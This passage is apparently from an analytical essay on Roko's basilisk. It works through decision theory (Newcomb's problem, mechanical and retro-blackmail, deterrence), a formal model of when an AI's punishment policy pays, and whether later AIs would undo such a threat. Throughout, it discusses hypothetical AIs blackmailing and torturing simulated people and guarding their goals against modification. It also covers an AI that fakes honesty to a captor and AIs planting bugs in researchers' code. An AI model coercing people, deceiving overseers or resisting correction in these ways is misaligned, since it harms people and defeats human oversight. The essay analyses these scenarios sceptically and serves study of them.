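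The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this rarely goes well for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might want to see both and make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted to know about happy people and move on, as scientists did after building colonies of contented rats, when some of them went back to measuring how long a rat will swim before it drowns.

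The AI also might not need real people. Alexander predicted that it would scan everyone, get rid of the originals and study simulations, most of them crude. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* similarly objects to xAI's plan on the grounds that happy, healthy, free humans are not a very efficient means of producing truths.

Alexander also doubted whether anyone could build an AI with the kind of curiosity Musk had in mind. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and several different goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that explored jungles and sent probes to Neptune might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It would then prefer an empty solar system, where it could be sure it knew everything. Another might judge how interesting something is by its complexity and prefer random noise to people. So we can't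 safely assume that an AI meant to explore would have no other goals.

These are good reasons to fear a curious AI, but they don't give it a motive to punish. People are punished for something they did, and could have avoided it by acting differently, whereas an experimenter picks whoever is useful. Suppose the AI simulates thousands of people from the 2010s to learn how humans respond to fear. Some of them may suffer terribly, if simulations can suffer. But people who gave all their money to AI research would be at least as interesting as those who gave nothing, so helping would have protected nobody. A person in 2010 who foresaw these experiments would have no reason to help the AI, and some reason to try to stop it.

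An AI that had already reconstructed the dead out of curiosity about their history would have done most of the work needed to punish them, so $c$ would fall to the resources needed to run some extra scenes. But it would still gain nothing from punishing them, so it would have no more motive than before.

### Which AIs the premise covers

Punishing humans would take effort and gain an AI nothing if it doesn't value punishment, has nobody left to influence by it, and chooses its actions by what they will cause. A lone explorer that has finished its journey could easily be like that, as could a paperclip maker that no longer needs zinc from humans or a scientist with no interest in what anyone deserves.

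A vindictive AI would have a motive to punish humans, and a young AI that still needs living people to fear it may have one too. An AI that expects to meet strangers might also have a motive, because a very small chance of gaining a useful reputation could outweigh the very small effort of punishing.

Wanting to explore doesn't determine how an AI makes decisions. The explorer at the start of this section had lost thirty galaxies and refused to use a thousand stars to punish people for it. But if making people certain that it would punish them could have prevented the loss, it would gladly have committed the thousand stars beforehand. Once the galaxies are gone, causal decision theory gives it no reason to follow through, but an AI that chooses whole policies might still do so.

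## When a policy of punishing could pay

In the two-move game, the AI decided whether to punish after the person had held back, so punishing could only use up stars. But the person held back because of a prediction about the AI. If that prediction was at all accurate, a different policy would have led to a different prediction, and perhaps to the person helping. An AI that takes this into account compares how it would have fared with a policy of punishing and with a policy of not punishing. It may find that it would have fared better with the policy of punishing, even though each act of punishment wastes stars.

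This is a serious reply to the claim that the AI would have no motive to punish, because agents who reason this way do better than causal reasoners in some well-known puzzles.

### Newcomb's problem

The most famous of these puzzles is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

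An agent finds two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise she left it empty.

A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because taking box A as well adds $1,000 whether or not box B holds the million. But the predictor usually foresees this choice, so box B is usually empty. Agents who take both boxes average $11,000 (1% of a million plus $1,000), while agents who take only box B average $990,000.

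An agent that follows functional decision theory takes only box B. The predictor has modelled the agent's decision procedure, so her prediction will almost always match its choice without any signal travelling back in time, much as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum.

The predictor doesn't even need to be very accurate. If she is right with probability $r$, taking only box B is better on average when

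$$1{,}000{,}000\,r > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1 - r) + 1{,}000,$$

which means when $r$ is above 0.5005. Somebody slightly better than a coin toss would do. So it isn't enough to object that people are bad at predicting a superintelligence. If the stakes are high enough, a bad prediction may still be good enough.

Many philosophers think that taking both boxes is still right, and that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that somebody could invent a problem to reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the alphabetically first option. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice, however the agent arrives at it, so anybody can collect the million by predictably leaving box A.

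The AI's situation is closer to a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A even after seeing the million. An agent that follows functional decision theory leaves the $1,000, because agents who would take it seldom see a full box B. An AI that already exists is like an agent looking at a full box B. It has what the threat was meant to secure, its existence, and it could keep the thousand stars that punishing would use up. But an AI with a policy of keeping them might have been less likely to exist.

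### Alice and Bob

In this comparison, the person in the past is the predictor. LessWrong's article on the basilisk describes a very good one. Alice lives before Bob, but she has a copy of his source code and is certain that he will exist one day. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Because she can read in the code what he will do, his threat influences her before he exists.

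If Bob follows causal decision theory, he can't blackmail Alice. By the time he runs, she has either left the money or not, and he won't waste resources on punishing her. Alice can see that in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he can take into account that Alice has in effect been running his code in her head. Whatever he decides is what she predicted. So it seems Bob can blackmail her.

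It only seems so, because Alice also chooses how to respond. The reasoning that lets two copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also lets Bob carry out a threat, but that doesn't mean Alice should give in. Roko's readers were much less able than Alice to predict anything, since they had no code to read.

### Whether to carry out a failed threat

Philosophers argued about a very similar question during the Cold War. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it could be right to form the intention but wrong to carry it out.

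He also argued that a rational and morally good agent in this position can't intend to retaliate, because it knows it will have conclusive reasons not to when the time comes. To protect itself, it would have to become less rational or less good.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka and applied the same reasoning to self-interest. Lewis argued that it may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior", because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, and one can be wise while the other is foolish. Lewis was answering David Gauthier, who argued in a 1984 paper that if it is rational to adopt the intention, it is also rational to act on it. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

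The disagreement matters for the AI because it can't commit itself in advance. Lewis's view would let it form the intention to punish before people made their choices, but it didn't exist then. It could later rewrite its own goals to make itself want to punish, but by then it would have no motive to do so. The basilisk argument therefore depends on something like Gauthier's 1984 view, on which an AI can act on the best policy without ever having adopted it. Agents that follow functional decision theory behave this way. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they always act as they would have committed themselves to act.

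In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) acknowledged some significant departures from his 1984 paper. According to MacIntosh (2013), the earlier theory supposedly counted both keeping an assurance and carrying out a failed threat as rational, while the later one counted only keeping the assurance as rational.

Keeping a bargain is different from carrying out a failed threat. Suppose you promise to help me with my harvest if I help you with yours. Once I have helped you, keeping your promise takes you a day's work, but you are still better off than if we had never made the deal. If you threaten to burn my barn unless I help you, and I refuse, burning it leaves you worse off than if you had never threatened me. So we can believe that an agent should keep its bargains, even with people who can only predict what it will do, without believing that it should carry out failed threats.

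This doesn't quite rule out the basilisk, which threatens many people at once. If enough of them helped, the AI might be better off overall with the threat than without it, even after using resources to punish the rest.

### Real threats and bluffs

Kavka's paradox arises only if a bluff would probably fail. That might happen if the defender is a bad liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or if the attacker is shrewd and knows the defender well. Otherwise, Kavka thought, bluffing is usually promising, and the defender doesn't have to intend anything terrible.

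An AI could also benefit from people's fear of punishment without punishing anyone. So a policy of punishing has to do better than a bluff, not just better than causal reasoning suggests.

To work out when it does, let $V$ be the value to the AI of existing, and let $g$ now be the rise in its chance of existing if people believe the threat. Let $b_1$ be the probability that people believe the threat if the AI really would punish them, and $b_0$ the probability if it wouldn't. The difference, $d = b_1 - b_0$, measures how well people can tell a real policy from a bluff. Let $q$ now be the chance that the AI has to punish people, and let $c$ still be what it gives up by doing so. Let $p_0$ be the AI's chance of existing if nobody fears it. The two policies then compare as follows.

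| AI's policy | Chance that it exists | Expected cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Really punishes | $p_0 + b_1 g$ | $qc$ |
| Bluffs | $p_0 + b_0 g$ | $0$ |

Multiply each chance of existing by $V$, take away the cost, and subtract the bluffer's total from the punisher's. What remains is $(b_1 - b_0)gV - qc$, so the real policy is better only if

$$d \times g \times V > q \times c.$$

Bluffing takes no effort here because the AI can't send messages to 2010. It simply doesn't punish anyone and benefits from anyone who wrongly expected punishment. The condition therefore also determines whether a policy of punishing is better than having no such policy.

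A causal reasoner would drop the left side completely, so only the cost would be left.

The quantity $d$ measures how much a person's belief in the threat depends on whether the AI will actually punish them, not how strong that belief is. Someone who is 90% sure that the AI will punish them, and would be just as sure if it were never going to, has a $d$ of zero. Someone else might think punishment unlikely, but put it at 3% if the AI is a punisher and 2% if it isn't. Their $d$ is 0.01, so their belief gives the AI more reason to punish than the first person's does, even though it is weaker.

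If $d$ is exactly zero, punishing everyone would be a bad policy however little time it took, even a billionth of the quarter-second estimated earlier. The people who found Roko's post convincing in 2010 may well have had a $d$ of zero, because they were responding to the post, which would have contained the same words whatever the AI eventually did.

### If the AI has a whole universe to gain

The AI's gain from existing could be so large that even a tiny $d$ seems enough to make punishing the better policy. Suppose the AI values every star it can reach equally. Twenty billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each make $V$ about $2 \times 10^{21}$ stars. Suppose also that the punishment uses up a thousand stars and that the AI is certain to have someone to punish, so $q$ is 1. The table shows how small $d$ can be before a bluff becomes the better policy. In the first row, the AI would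 exist anyway, and people's belief only makes it exist ten years earlier, which lets it reach thirty more galaxies.

| What people's belief would gain the AI | Expected gain in stars | Break-even value of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years' head start | $3 \times 10^{12}$ | about 1 in 3 billion |
| One in a million more chance of existing | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 1 in 2 trillion |
| One in a hundred more chance of existing | $2 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 in 20 million billion |

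The AI could lower these figures further by punishing only a few people, chosen by lottery. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible enough punishment can be a reason to help, so the AI could save nearly all of the resources it would otherwise use on punishment.

With these numbers, it might seem reckless to say that $d$ is too small, because that would require being sure that a person's guess about a future AI contains less than one part in two trillion of real information about it.

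But we also need to know that $d$ is positive. People's guesses might be slightly worse than chance. For instance, an AI that really would punish people might come from a careless project that nobody expects to produce anything so calculating. If we have no idea whether $d$ is a trillionth above zero or a trillionth below it, the average is zero, and multiplying it by $V$ still gives zero. The AI may be able to work out the sign better than we can, but then the argument depends on what it finds, which we can't infer from the size of $V$.

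The sign of $g$ is doubtful too, because the threat could provoke the angry mob that Roko sided with. If belief in the threat makes two people campaign against AI for each one it persuades to help, $g$ could easily be negative. A vast $V$ would then give the AI a very strong reason not to be a punisher, at least in any way that people can detect.

### Can anyone tell the difference?

Yudkowsky made the argument about bluffing in a 2014 Reddit thread, which LessWrong's article quotes at length. He accepted that the obvious objection, that punishing gains the AI nothing, relies on causal decision theory, and that people who reject mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma implicitly reject that objection too. But he argued that an AI that could influence people this way would much prefer to have them believe in the blackmail and not use any resources carrying it out.

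Yudkowsky compared this to a player in the prisoner's dilemma who wants the other player to expect cooperation and so cooperate, but who then defects. To rule that out, the players need very strong knowledge of each other. Two AIs that badly wanted to cooperate might manage it. He thought that "literally nobody on Earth" knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail by a future AI, even if they tried. He also asked why anyone would go to such trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to hurt them.

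He said there were other obstacles but wouldn't describe them, in case somebody found a way around them. That may have been prudent, but undisclosed arguments are hard to assess, so the case depends on the obstacle he did describe.

In an online forum exchange in 2026, someone who feared the basilisk asked for a clear reason not to, and several people replied with versions of Yudkowsky's argument. One wrote that a human can't model a superintelligence nearly well enough to tell an AI that needs to torture them from one that only lets them think so, and that the AI, knowing this, would know it needn't bother. The same person recalled an earlier argument in which someone asked whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below one in $10^{24}$. Nate Soares, who wrote the functional decision theory paper with Yudkowsky, had answered, "Flatly: yes." If $d$ were that small,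 punishing would fall short of breaking even by a factor of at least 50 million in every row of the table.

The worried user thought that a detailed model might be unnecessary. We can't predict the moves of a chess program far better than us, but we can predict that it would give up a pawn rather than its queen. Similarly, we might know that a superintelligence would want to exist without understanding most of its mind. In a longer version of this reply, whether the AI punishes people depends on only one fairly simple piece of reasoning, which a human can follow.

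The chess comparison doesn't help much with $d$. We can't tell real punishers from bluffers by knowing that an AI wants to exist, because both want to exist. The comparison would help only if a strong chess program sometimes pretended to value its queen and we could tell when it was pretending.

The argument from a simple piece of reasoning is better, since two minds that follow the same valid proof will reach the same conclusion, but here the proof would be circular. The AI gains from punishing only if people can tell that it would punish, and they are supposed to be able to tell only by working out that it gains. The AI might have a reason to punish if people could tell, but it has none if they can't, and then they are wrong to expect punishment. Both possibilities are consistent, so people can't find out which is true by thinking hard about the argument.

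The people in the exchange also estimated the danger very differently. The worried user thought that responding to the basilisk almost certainly changed the chance of something significant happening by more than one in a thousand. Another participant preferred one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. Neither based the number on a calculation, so I wouldn't put much weight on either.

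An AI's builders are probably the people best able to tell what its policy is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, considered an AI whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If they were equally good at recognising a punisher, they would believe 90% of real threats and 10% of bluffs, so $d$ would be 0.8. But by the time they can examine the AI that closely, they have nearly finished building it, so the threat can't speed up its creation by much. They can also change the AI. Years earlier, the people whose help might have mattered most had no AI to examine.

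The same problem affects friendly bargains. Suppose somebody is holding a paperclip-making AI captive and will release it if it would spend half the universe on things humans like. An AI that intends to cheat can look exactly like an honest one, so its captor releases it too, and it gets twice as many paperclips as an honest one would. People disagree about how far this rules out any deal. Soares has argued that decision theory won't save humanity from an AI with other goals, while the blog post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* argues against him.

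### Why a known refuser is not worth threatening

Even if people could read the AI's policy perfectly, so that $d$ is 1, they could still refuse to be influenced by it. If they would act the same way whether or not they believed the threat, $g$ is zero and the AI gains nothing from a policy of punishing.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated this with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. To avoid the loss, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

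A causal reasoner who receives the demand pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she can safely target causal reasoners. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses, because if its decision procedure refuses in this situation, the blackmailer will have predicted that and never started the program.

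Refusing with the letter already in your hand sounds mad, and with a perfect predictor it never happens. It can happen if she makes mistakes. Let $e$ be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $1{,}000{,}000 \times e$ dollars on average, while someone who always pays loses $1,000 every time. Refusing is better if $e$ is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the example of an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. Their agent refuses even when it knows that this is one of the mistakes and that it is about to lose a million. Above 0.1%, it pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which it would pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

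So functional decision theory doesn't imply that people should refuse every threat regardless of the consequences. The rule from the case of the vindictive AI also applies to the basilisk. Refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of being punished anyway is below $h/P$, the loss from helping divided by the loss from being punished. But this rule would settle whether to refuse only if helping guaranteed a person's safety, and other AIs might make the opposite demand.

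Mechanical blackmail also differs from the basilisk in how much the threatener stands to lose by carrying out the threat. The blackmailer has to be careful because a mistake would ruin her. An AI that can punish everybody using the resources of a thousand stars can be careless without losing much. It might threaten all of humanity on the chance that a few people give in, and punish the others to keep its policy simple.

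But a better policy would apply only to people whose actions the threat could have changed. Punishing anyone else would use resources, however few, and gain nothing. An AI that was good enough at predicting people would exclude those who would refuse regardless, and everyone else would already have helped, so it would have nobody to punish. Any punishment that did happen would come from errors or chance, as when someone meant to help but lost their nerve.

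### Blackmail that starts in the past

An obvious remedy for causal reasoners is to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer arrives, and they would even pay for the chance to do so. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case, which they called retro-blackmail, where this remedy fails.

An AI has grown rich on the stock market. A dishonourable but truthful researcher obtains a copy of the AI's original source code and threatens to release a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident, from studying the code, that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher takes the code but before the researcher decides what to do.

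The AI would be better off as a program that uses this chance to make itself refuse, because the researcher would see that in the original code and give up. But a causal reasoner doesn't change itself. The researcher already has the code, so the AI treats what that copy will do as a fact it can't affect. If the copy looks like it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and paying is cheaper than refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculated that such an AI might spend up to $49 million to keep anyone from fixing it.

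An agent that follows updateless decision theory refuses to pay, even if it had no chance to bind itself first. In one version of the theory, it ranks the possible results from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. Starting with the best, it looks for a policy that it can prove would lead to that result. It can't prove that paying would lead to losing nothing, since the researcher blackmails agents who pay, but it can prove that refusing would, because the copy the researcher studies would also refuse.

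Some people who fear the basilisk think they learned that they could refuse only when it was too late. Retro-blackmail suggests that the delay needn't matter if the blackmailer's decision depends on what the victim's way of reasoning leads them to do, whenever they do it. Yudkowsky recommended a similar policy in 2010, telling forum members to accept mutually beneficial deals of this kind and ignore all attempts at blackmail. He thought this was obviously right but admitted he couldn't yet prove it formally.

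Soares and Fallenstein showed that a causal reasoner able to rewrite itself will prepare for predictions that others have yet to make, because it can still influence them, but will see no benefit in preparing for predictions made before the rewrite. The basilisk's victims made their predictions before it existed. So an AI that started out as a causal reasoner wouldn't turn itself into the basilisk, however much it improved its own reasoning.

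One participant in the 2026 exchange made this argument. The worried user replied that the AI might learn a logical decision theory before it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to go back. The first participant answered that learning about a theory doesn't mean adopting it. That seems right to me, but somebody could still build an AI that followed such a theory from the beginning, or accidentally train one that did.

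### What nobody has proved

No agreed theory settles which agents can blackmail which others. Yudkowsky and Soares said they didn't know whether functional decision theory was the best possible decision theory. They had found no fair problem in which it did worse than its rivals, where a fair problem is roughly one that rewards agents only for what they do, or would do, in it. But they had no precise definition of fairness, so they couldn't test whether this held for all fair problems.

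The theory also depends on working out what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different answer than it actually does. For a fixed program, that is like asking what would follow if 2 plus 2 equaled 5. Soares and Fallenstein reported that nobody had a satisfactory way to do this. The version of updateless decision theory that handles retro-blackmail needs a machine that can determine which proofs exist, which no real computer can do in general. This version can also give wrong answers, even about very simple programs.

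Another open question is how much the AI should pretend not to know when it picks a policy. If it sets aside the fact that it exists, raising its chance of existing looks worth the resources spent on punishing. If it keeps that fact in mind, $g$ disappears from the calculation and punishing is a waste again. It could also set aside its own existence but remember that people in 2010 mostly rejected Roko's post. Each choice gives a different answer, and the idea of choosing a policy in advance doesn't determine which choice the AI should make.

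The advice to refuse threats depends on the other side adjusting to the refusal. Soares and Fallenstein described a game, devised by Slepnev, in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars; otherwise, both get nothing. A human plays against an AI that can predict the human perfectly and follows updateless decision theory. The human writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, because a dollar is better than nothing.

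Soares and Fallenstein found this result uncomfortable because the better predictor does worse. The result helps anyone who wants to ignore the basilisk, since a stubborn person can win against an AI that adapts to them. But the AI could also be stubborn and punish people however firmly they refuse, and then a person who could predict this would do better to give in. Nobody has shown which of them should adapt. If neither does, as when both players write 9, the person is punished and the AI spends resources on a punishment that gains it nothing.

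## Could a later AI undo or rewrite the threat?

Even an AI that intends to punish people might never do it, because another AI could stop it first. How likely this is depends on how long the plan has to last and who would want to change it.

### What tampering can do

A later AI could tamper with an earlier one by changing, replacing or deleting it or its plans. Tampering could prevent a punishment or stop one in progress, but it couldn't undo suffering that had already happened, even if the later AI freed the victim or erased their memory of it.

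Deleting the earlier AI might not end the punishment. It could have left simulated people in a sealed computer programmed to keep punishing them, and the later AI would have to find that computer too.

The later AI might be an improved version of the punishing AI, made when the punishing AI rewrites its own code or builds a successor. It might also be a rival that somebody on Earth builds afterwards, or an AI from another civilization that the punishing AI meets in space. The punishing AI decides whether to create an improved version, and it can try to prevent a rival on Earth, but it cannot prevent an alien AI that already exists.

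### How long a threat lasts

Suppose that tampering happens at a constant rate $h$. (This $h$ has nothing to do with the loss from helping in the two-move game.) The threat then survives a delay $T$ with probability

$$e^{-hT},$$

the same formula that describes radioactive decay. Take a rate of one rewrite per million years on average. Nobody knows the real rate, but this one is generous to the AI, since no human institution has lasted even a hundredth as long.

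| Delay before the punishment | Chance that the threat survives |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% |
| 200,000 years (crossing the Milky Way and returning) | 82% |
| 5 million years (a first report from Andromeda) | 0.7% |
| 10 billion years | about 1 in $10^{4343}$ |

The AI can't make up for a long delay by threatening something worse. Suppose that being punished would be a million times as bad as helping, and that people are sure the AI will exist. They have a reason to help as long as the threat has more than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, which it does for delays of up to 13.8 million years. Making the punishment another million times worse adds only another 13.8 million years. For a threat to work after ten billion years, the punishment would have to be about $10^{4343}$ times as bad as helping.

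An AI that punishes people immediately avoids nearly all of this risk. On fast enough computers, the whole punishment takes a thousand years, and the AI has a 99.9% chance of finishing it. Even at ordinary speed, the victims would be punished for about a million years on average before a later AI interrupted.

Tampering defeats the threat only because the AI waits to punish people until it has finished exploring, which gives other AIs billions of years to intervene. An AI that wanted people to take its threat seriously would punish them before it left or leave a machine behind to do it.

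The rate probably wouldn't stay constant, though. An AI might be easy to rewrite at first and become almost impossible to rewrite as it ages. If there is a 1% chance that the AI can make itself permanently safe from tampering, the threat has at least a 1% chance of lasting ten billion years, however quickly it would disappear otherwise. We could rely on the last row of the table only if we were almost certain that no AI could be that stable.

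### Would the AI guard its goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification, which is a reason to expect those goals to be very stable. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a later transcript, gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against what it used to want. If it can foresee this, it has a strong reason to keep the arsonist away from its code.

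Bostrom (2012) called this "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Bostrom suggested that for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies, keeping the same goals is a key part of survival. An AI that explores by sending out copies has another reason to protect its goals, because a copy whose goals changed on the way could become a rival that controls a galaxy.

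Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They modelled an agent that can change itself in any way at any time. At each step, the agent uses its goal to score the situation between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for less by a factor $\gamma$. They found that the agent's behaviour depends on which goal it uses to score the future.

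Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can change its goal so that every outcome scores 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the program scores 0.5 per step on average by playing chess. If it keeps its goal, its expected total is

$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.9} = 5.$$

If the program uses the bug to change its goal, it will score a total of 10 under the new goal. Under its old goal, the change is worth about 0, because the altered program will no longer try to win. Everitt and colleagues called an agent hedonistic if it scores each moment by the goal it will have at that moment, and such an agent uses the bug. A realistic agent, in their terms, foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present goal, so it leaves the bug alone.

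Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent which starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof of a similar result, but it relied on the assumption that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The later proof doesn't need that assumption.

This supports the idea that a punishing AI could last, but it doesn't cover a rival's attack, because the model includes only changes the agent makes to itself. It also applies only to the agent's final goals. Bostrom noted that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more.

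That exception matters because an exploring AI doesn't ultimately want to punish anybody. Any plan to punish people would be at most a means of having existed sooner. A realistic agent compares plans by what they will lead to from now on, so it would delete this one and keep the thousand stars. Guarding its goals would preserve the threat only if the AI wanted punishment as an end in itself, or if it followed a logical decision theory that required keeping the policy.

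An AI might also discard part of its goals to save space. Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for this when storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. The basilisk would save very little space this way, since the data for everyone alive would fit in a small lump of diamond. But an AI that had come to doubt it would ever use the data might still discard it.

The AI could prevent rivals on Earth if it were a singleton. To remain one while it explored, it would have to leave something on Earth to keep watch. If it took everything to Andromeda, it would hear about a new rival on Earth 2.5 million years late and need at least as long to return. A copy left on Earth would solve this if it kept the same goals. Being a singleton on Earth wouldn't protect the AI from a stronger one that started elsewhere. Bostrom admitted that the possible existence of other superintelligences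 complicates an AI's reasoning in ways we don't fully understand.

### Could it edit itself into idleness?

Menezes (2016) argued in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that a superintelligence designed by humans would not remain stable. The argument uses a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid. An AI gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses a point for every move. If the tiles are two moves from the right order, it can score at most 98. But if it can rewrite the scoring rule to give an infinite score whatever happens, it will do that and leave the tiles where they are.

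Menezes concluded that every designed superintelligence will eventually do the same and become inert. Safeguards would only delay this, because a superintelligence can by definition find ways around them that its designers couldn't imagine.

If Menezes is right, an AI that postponed punishment until after exploring would probably never punish anyone, and it would stop exploring too. An AI that punished people at once might finish before it learned to edit its goals. If it became idle halfway through the punishment, it wouldn't necessarily switch off the machines it had already set to work.

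Menezes concluded that the better designers protect an AI's goals, the more dangerous it is. While the AI still can't edit its goals, it might start a process of artificial evolution, which would favour AIs that put their own survival above everything else. Better protection gives it more time to do this.

The argument has a gap where the AI compares 98 with infinity. Infinity is the score under the new rule, but the AI has to choose while it still has the old one, which gives no points for an unsolved puzzle. Menezes's AI is therefore hedonistic in the sense Everitt and colleagues defined, whereas a realistic one would solve the puzzle.

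Some real systems could still behave this way. Everitt and colleagues warned that building an AI to maximize its score at each moment gives it an incentive to change its goal. Omohundro described a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in a register that counts its wins. It could increase the number without playing. So Menezes's argument gives us reason to expect that some AIs will become idle, but not that all will.

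Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) questioned goal-guarding in a different way in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argued that an agent doesn't fail at anything by abandoning a goal, since afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives an example, simplified here, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, the wall stays unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it to be blue. A critic in the paper's online discussion replied that not pressing the button is a mistake on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows her choice will prevent it.

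The critic's reply is convincing if Marian's goal on the first day is about how the wall will look later, and a goal of exploring the universe is certainly about the future. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue only that abandoning a goal wouldn't be irrational as a choice of means. They don't predict that AIs will do it, and we can infer little from their argument about how often it would happen.

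### Why it might fear its own improved version

A punishing AI might accidentally lose its goals while trying to make itself more intelligent. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (posted online in May 2023 and published by Lawfare in 2024), the law professor Peter Salib argued that this danger would deter many AIs from trying. He said the usual reasons for humans to fear a smarter AI also apply to an AI that is thinking about building one.

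Suppose humans train an AI to make paperclips, but it comes to care about bending metal instead. It builds a more capable AI and trains it for the same task. The new AI finds that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and comes to care about casting. It makes more paperclips, as the humans wanted, but this is a disaster for the first AI, which cares about bending. Both want the same metal, and the new AI has a reason to destroy the old one before the old one can interfere.

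Exact copies don't always avoid the problem. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will want to do the bending instead. Running the same program on faster hardware is safer, though Salib thought a large increase in speed alone might lead to new goals.

The basilisk's goal has the same feature, because the basilisk punishes people for not helping to create *it*. A successor that inherited those words might apply them to its own creation, though people from the 2010s could have played no direct part in that. To prevent this, the original would have to specify that "it" means the first version.

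Salib expected AIs to recognize the danger of improving themselves first, then become able to do it, and only later become able to do it safely. In that case, they would stop at about human level until they found a way to pass on their goals. They might also cooperate to stop humans from building better AIs, for instance by putting bugs in researchers' code. Salib conceded that competition might push them into improving themselves anyway, as it does with human companies.

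The basilisk has to be a superintelligence, so an AI that stopped improving itself at human level could not be the basilisk. If an AI waited to improve itself until it could pass on its goals reliably, its later versions would probably keep any desire to punish people. If it did not wait, its goals might change many times before it could reconstruct the dead, and by then it might not care who had helped the original AI.

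A threat that disappeared this way would probably not return. Salib wrote in a reply to readers on the AI Alignment Forum that a successor with different goals would try to keep them and would not change back.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. But greater intelligence helps with an AI's present goal only if the improved AI still has that goal, so the disagreement is partly about how hard it is to pass goals on. Nobody has shown how a superintelligence could be certain of passing on its goals.

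### Why would a later AI bother?

The later AI also needs a motive to rescue humans. If it doesn't care about them, it has no reason to do so, just as a causal reasoner had no reason to punish them.

A later AI might end the punishment without meaning to. The earlier AI would control energy and matter that the later one could use, perhaps across billions of galaxies. The later AI could take over the earlier one's computers and wipe whatever they were running, including the punishment. But it might overlook a few swimming pools' worth of hardware, or decide that clearing them was not worth the effort.

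A benevolent AI has a better reason to intervene, because it would care about the victims. It would want to stop their suffering even if doing so influenced no one else.

In 2010 Yudkowsky suggested that a benevolent AI could also make blackmail pointless by cancelling out the effects of what people did under real blackmail. The aim, in his words as quoted in LessWrong's article, was to "obliterate the motive of any superintelligences to engage in blackmail". If people's fear brought the basilisk into existence ten years early and gained it thirty galaxies, for example, a stronger, benevolent AI could take those galaxies away. If the basilisk's policy depended on that gain, the basilisk would have had no reason to adopt the policy.

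Unlike rescuing the victims, this would work even if the benevolent AI arrived after the punishment was over, as long as the basilisk could have predicted what it would do. But the benevolent AI would have to be strong enough to take the galaxies. It would also have to work out how much of the basilisk's success came from fear, which could be very difficult billions of years later.

In the 2026 forum exchange, the worried user discussed a related deterrent. If intelligent life is common, some civilizations may build AIs that protect living beings, and one of these might attack an AI that had tortured the species that created it. The user supposed that an AI that punished humans would lose one millionth of its territory on average. A policy of punishing humans would then be worthwhile only if it raised the AI's chance of existing by at least a similar amount.

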